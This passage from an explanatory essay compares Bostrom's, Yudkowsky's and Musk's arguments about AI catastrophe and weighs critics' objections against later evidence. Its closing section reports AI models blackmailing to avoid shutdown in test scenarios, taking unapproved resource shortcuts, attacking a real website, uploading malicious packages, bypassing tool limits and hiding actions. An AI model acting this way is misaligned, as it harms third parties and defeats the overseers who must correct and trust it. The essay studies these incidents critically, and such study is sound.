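Two famous misjudgements do not show how often experts are wrong, and Yudkowsky admits that people who said "decades" were sometimes right. He has better evidence that researchers put little thought into their forecasts. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, including a robot that empties a dishwasher without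 breaking anything. He also cites a survey in which one group of researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could automate all occupations, while another gave 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A commenter on the essay suggested that part of the gap arose because the first group had just given dates for a series of progressively harder jobs, and may have pushed the last date later to be consistent.

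The essay argues that nobody outside the leading project can predict well when AGI will arrive, so waiting for an agreed signal means waiting too long. It does not predict that AGI is near.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They expect every person on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the book argues that this leaves it with goals that nobody chose and nobody can read. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.

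In the chapter, Yudkowsky had already described this danger as one path to catastrophe, in which researchers keep adding algorithms that work, without understanding the whole, and trust the result to be friendly. By 2025 he thought the entire industry was on that path.

His confidence and his remedy changed much more. The chapter calls smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face", but Yudkowsky ends it by saying that fallible humans could succeed in building what he called Friendly AI, and that "maybe then we can win." In 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that it was not their job to predict whether things would go well or badly, whereas the book does predict the outcome if the condition in its title is met.

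The chapter says that giving up a technology tends to need "an impossible unanimous strategy", and in it Yudkowsky declines to argue for restricting supercomputers. The 2010 paper doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty. The book calls for such a treaty, which would impose a worldwide halt, monitor advanced chips and, as a last resort, allow force against those who defy it. Yudkowsky has not found an easy way to enforce one, but he has come to think that going without it would be worse. Friend, writing in May 2018, could only have reported the earlier position, so it would be unfair to check his essay against the book.

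### Musk's statements

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reprints this message and a second from the same day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) pairs the first message with a cooler remark by Bostrom, who had told a conference that people should be scared of new technology, "but scared about the right things."

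That October, at an MIT symposium, Musk called AI possibly the "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* quotes his demon comparison at greater length, including the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "It doesn't work out," Musk said. He was warning about overconfidence. The shorter version, "we are summoning the demon", omits that point and suggests malice, an idea Bostrom and Yudkowsky both reject. Musk also wanted governments to start regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

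Musk then helped to develop the technology he had warned about. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, on the theory that advanced AI would be safer if its benefits were widely shared than if one company controlled it. He left the board in February 2018. At the South by Southwest festival the next month, two months before Friend's essay, he said that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, dropping the "potentially" from his earlier warning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, and the same year he started his own AI company, xAI.

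In March 2025 Musk put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10% to 20%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). The same article reports a July 2026 interview with The Economist in which he said he expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all people in about five years. He saw no way to stop it and said that even if there were a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. When the interviewer asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding, he said yes, supposing he could do nothing about it. His philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) put the phrase in its headline because OpenAI disclosed the next day that some of its models had escaped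 control in a security test.

Musk's first reason was that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, it makes no difference whether anyone should. His second reason compared AI to a risky rocket flight, but a rocket passenger has agreed to the flight, and most of humanity has not agreed to the risk from AI. Musk owns an AI company, which gives him a motive to favour these conclusions but does not make them false.

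Musk's safety proposals are now modest. He would give AI values that include caring about people. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he would also have rival companies examine each other's models before release, since officials lack the technical knowledge. He does not expect people to remain in charge, and when asked about ten years from now, he compared humanity to chimpanzees.

Musk's 10% to 20% figure is still cited, though his alarm has faded. Guénet (2026) reports in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* that Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that Musk had given him the figure. That month, at a technology summit in Los Angeles, Musk joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026). His remark about summoning the demon is also still quoted. A week after the Economist interview appeared, Afifi-Sabet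 (2026) presented it as a quote of the day in *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*.

### Three different views

| | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | A plausible default after an intelligence explosion (2014); no estimate in his 2026 paper | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods (2025) | 10% to 20% (2025) |
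| Timing | AGI is on its way (2025) | Nobody can forecast it reliably (2017) | AI smarter than all people combined in about five years (2026) |
| Mechanism | A capable AI pursues a badly chosen goal and gains a decisive lead | Training produces goals nobody intended, and the AI is indifferent to people | Seldom explained; people lose control to something much smarter |
| Remedy | Move quickly to AGI, then be ready to pause before full deployment (2026) | A worldwide halt (2025) | Keep building, instil good values, let rivals check each other (2026) |

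The two men's probabilities also measure different things. Yudkowsky's near certainty applies only if someone builds superintelligence, whereas Musk's figure seems to cover whatever actually happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability, but expects governments to step in and so sees only a 20% chance that anyone will build it. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, which is within Musk's range. Yet that person would want governments to keep stepping in, while Musk would keep building.

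It is accurate to report that "Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk warn that AI could destroy us", but this doesn't tell readers which objections apply to which of them. If AI progress stalls for ten years, Musk's dates will be wrong, but the argument in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay will be unaffected. As with their two versions of the paperclip story, solving the problem that worries Bostrom could leave Yudkowsky's unsolved. A reader persuaded by all three would also not know whether to support a ban, a pause or xAI.

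Musk's fame did have an effect. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky credits Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* with "heaving a rock through the Overton Window", the range of opinions that people can voice without ridicule. By that account, the tweet changed what people felt able to say, but it gave them no reason to believe Bostrom beyond a suggestion to read him. HotHardware took the demon remark seriously because many people consider Musk a genius, and then wondered whether he meant it. He may well have, but his sincerity is not evidence that AI resembles a demon, and running rocket and car companies does not make him an authority on the goals of machines that do not exist yet.

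Musk now has some relevant knowledge, since he owns an AI company and talks to the people who run others, so his guesses about timing deserve some weight. His level of alarm deserves much less, because in 2026 he decided to enjoy the ride even though his estimate of the danger had not come down. Anyone who became frightened in 2014 because he was frightened should, by the same reasoning, have relaxed when he did.

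## Where critics disagree and what later evidence shows

Critics object to different parts of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's reasoning, so a good answer to one critic often doesn't address the others.

### Emotions and the will to dominate

In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued that a computer could not "want" to turn the world into paperclips unless it had emotions. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that people want to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection is a competition, and that nothing about intelligence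 itself requires those goals.

Torres (2017) answered Shermer in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Torres argued that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target, and that builders who destroy an ant colony to put up houses do not hate ants. By this argument, an AI "wants" an outcome if it picks the actions that lead to that outcome.

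Torres is right about this, and Pinker's own premise that goals are separate from intelligence supports the point, since it is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want power for its own sake. Bostrom agrees, but thinks the machine might seek power as a means to something else.

Pinker's better objection is that the paperclip story is "self-refuting". It requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter at will but misunderstands a simple request. Bostrom answers the last point by saying that the machine could understand the request perfectly and still pursue a different goal. On testing, Pinker points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. But engineers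 achieved much of that by learning from accidents, which is possible only if people survive the first serious one.

Settling this dispute doesn't require knowing whether machines have feelings, because the missile can pursue a target without them. It would help to know whether AI systems seek resources even though they have no evolutionary history of fighting over food and mates, and researchers have begun to test that.

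### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true, so an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

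These critics think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrower sense of the word. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they see no reason why the machine could not think about its goals, as people do, and give up a stupid one. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the machine may be no more dangerous than a program that plays superb Go and never thinks about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, the program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and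 bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of such things could not also realise that killing everyone would be bad, and they call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly consider the thought, but whether it would agree depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe it. If it means "causes suffering", the program can agree and carry on, because suffering has nothing to do with its goal.

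Häggström agrees with Bostrom that a paperclip maximizer would normally keep its goal, because it would judge any alternative goal by the number of paperclips that would result. But he describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

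Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people revise their goals. But people have many goals and usually judge one by the others. In one of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess, presumably because the adult cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Such cases do not show that an agent with a single final goal would ever drop it, so the objection fails against the agent Bostrom imagines. It may work better against real AI systems, which might have competing tendencies instead of one fixed goal. Häggström admits that his own reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

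He also explains that reflection would make a superintelligence moral only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader who gives it a 30% chance and would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10% would lower that risk to 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, if the true morality protects people. But it might not protect them if, as Bostrom's book considers possible, only pleasure matters. A moral machine might then convert human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

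No experiment can show whether moral truths exist, but researchers could give increasingly capable systems strange goals and see whether the systems abandon those goals after thinking them over. If different systems kept arriving at the same humane values, the orthogonality thesis would matter much less in practice. Müller and Cannon accept that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves study. They also think badly designed instrumental AI could do very serious damage without being superintelligent.

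### Possible or likely

Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence is possible and could follow human-level AI within years. But in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) objects to the step from "possible" to "likely". The orthogonality thesis covers only what could happen "in principle". He writes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about that.

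He makes the same complaint about instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold for a "wide range" of goals. That could mean 90% of the AI systems people are likely to build, or 0.01%, and nobody knows which. People will design a mind, teach it and interact with it as it develops, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses writers of defending a modest claim about possibility and then using it as if it showed hostile AI was probable.

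Goertzel is right that we can't derive a probability from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom limits to logical possibility in a footnote. But we also can't conclude that the AI will turn out well just because people will design it. Yudkowsky argues that modern training produces goals the designers did not choose. Goertzel says the odds of AI killing everyone are "not that high", but he has no better way of calculating them than Bostrom does.

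Shermer argues that the danger is improbable because it depends on a long series of ifs. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five: people build human-level AI, it fully understands how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and nobody manages to switch it off. As with the premises of Bostrom's argument, the result depends on how likely each step is. Five steps at 90% each would still give a 59% chance, so the number of steps alone is weak evidence that the danger is improbable. The same disaster might also happen another way, for example if engineers made the AI superintelligent themselves. Shermer adds that no prediction of apocalypse has ever come true, but any living observer would see the same record, because a correct prediction would have left no survivors.

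Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested three objections that often appear in the media. One, the argument from checkpoints, is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "Don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Other critics point out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

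Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself, hack into other systems or talk people into helping it. They derive these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence, so this reply convinces only readers who already believe that a machine could be that capable. Their stronger reply is that, before anyone builds one, people would have to recognise the danger in time and competing companies would have to stop together. When the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Schmidt himself said that year that AI posed an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of misuse.

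Another popular objection is that AI is dangerous only because of human weaknesses such as carelessness, so people should work on those, not superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this claim is true but useless if every possible disaster is blamed on human weakness. They also found little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

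Refuting bad reasons for calm does not show that catastrophe is likely, and Swoboda and colleagues do not claim it does. Expert opinion is not much help either. According to Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe's article in MIT Technology Review, Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. That 15% combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", and only "extremely bad" means an existential catastrophe.

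No superintelligence has existed yet, so nobody can measure the probability directly. The most useful substitutes would be figures on how often training produces unintended goals and how often developers notice them before release. If unintended goals became rarer and developers caught a larger share of them as AI became more capable, Goertzel's optimism would look much more justified.

### How near superintelligence is

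In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he was astonished that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence in an interview about his 2025 book. Newport compares this to lecturing on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first explaining why anyone should expect one to be cloned. He thinks that people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking, after ChatGPT came out, what would happen *when* it did. The usual answer to how it would be built is that AI will design better AI. Newport considers this a sleight of hand because, he says, nobody knows how to make today's systems good enough to start the process.

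An AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied below his post. Suppose, the researcher wrote, that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and that the optimists expected one in five years and the sceptics in fifteen. In that case, the researcher argued, somebody *should* be giving talks about fences.

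Older versions of Newport's objection have a similar weakness. Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the reply that people are already putting enormous resources into the trip to Mars. A better comparison would be moving everyone there without planning what they will breathe.

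The evidence about AI has changed greatly since 2018. In 2019 Pinker could still describe each AI system as an "idiot savant" with little ability to deal with problems it was not set up to solve. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could audit a ledger, manage a cloud-computing budget, run a software deployment and answer support tickets. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models these four jobs and three others. Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but this is no longer true of systems that write and deploy software and carry out long series of steps on their own.

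General competence is not superintelligence, and Newport is entitled to ask for evidence that one will lead to the other. His objection weakens Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide halt more than it weakens Yudkowsky's argument about the danger. As Russell and Dafoe point out, Bostrom's book does not claim that a breakthrough is close, and its reasoning would be just as strong if superintelligence were a century away. But a halt would have immediate drawbacks, so anyone who proposes one has to show either that the danger may come soon or that people would not see it coming. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms argues the second.

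The best test would be whether AI shortens the time needed to develop the next generation of AI, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If each generation arrived faster than the one before, what Newport calls sleight of hand would begin to look like a forecast. His doubts would be better supported if AI wrote nearly all the code and progress continued at the old pace.

### Instrumental goals in real systems

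Goertzel suggested in 2015 that researchers could investigate Bostrom's fears by experimenting on AI systems less capable than people. Ten years later, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which the model read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, and other companies' models behaved similarly.

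The 96% is an upper figure from scenarios designed to put the model under pressure, so it is very little evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a study by Lynch and colleagues that tested 16 models in such scenarios. A harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so it may just have been solving a puzzle. The reasons some models gave for their actions also concerned the company's interests rather than their own survival. The review rates self-preservation in current AI as only "weakly plausible".

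*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such behaviour to instrumental convergence rather than a survival instinct. Anthropic instead traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). If Anthropic is right, Claude was imitating stories about AI, possibly including stories about this debate, and had not worked out that survival would serve its goal. Imitation can do just as much harm, but it is not evidence for Bostrom's thesis. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way.

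Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. Each of the seven jobs had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval. They ran eight versions of every job three times for each model, changing one condition at a time.

| | Runs | Shortcuts taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 1,680 | 86 | 5.1% |
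| Two Gemini models | 336 | 57 | 17.0% |
| The other eight models | 1,344 | 29 | 2.2% |

The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points (about 33 extra cases in 210 runs), when the official procedure could not work and the shortcut was the only way to finish. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The first result is roughly what Bostrom would predict, since the models sought extra resources more often when the task required them. But they did not take the shortcut in most of those runs. The tasks were short, and some of the shortcuts were not instrumental goals in Bostrom's sense, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an AI would pursue a goal over months.

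There have also been real incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The false information may not fully explain this behavior, because Mythos 5 still attacked in a follow-up assessment after Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. In every incident the models kept working on their assigned exercise, though in some cases they tried to stop.

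Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, covers less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

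Evidence on whether AI models avoid oversight is mixed. Anthropic has published case studies in which models hid what they had done, but it found no attempt to hide anything in the cybersecurity incidents.

In the October cases, Claude seems to have treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing a task. This supports Torres's point that a system can cause trouble without malice, and it is some evidence that goal-directed AI will override limits people care about. It is much weaker evidence for the lasting pursuit of survival and resources that Bostrom describes. If he is right, the same instrumental goals should appear in systems with very different assignments, disappear when they stop being useful, and become more common as systems get better at planning. A proper test would require long, ordinary tasks that do not resemble stories about rogue AI.
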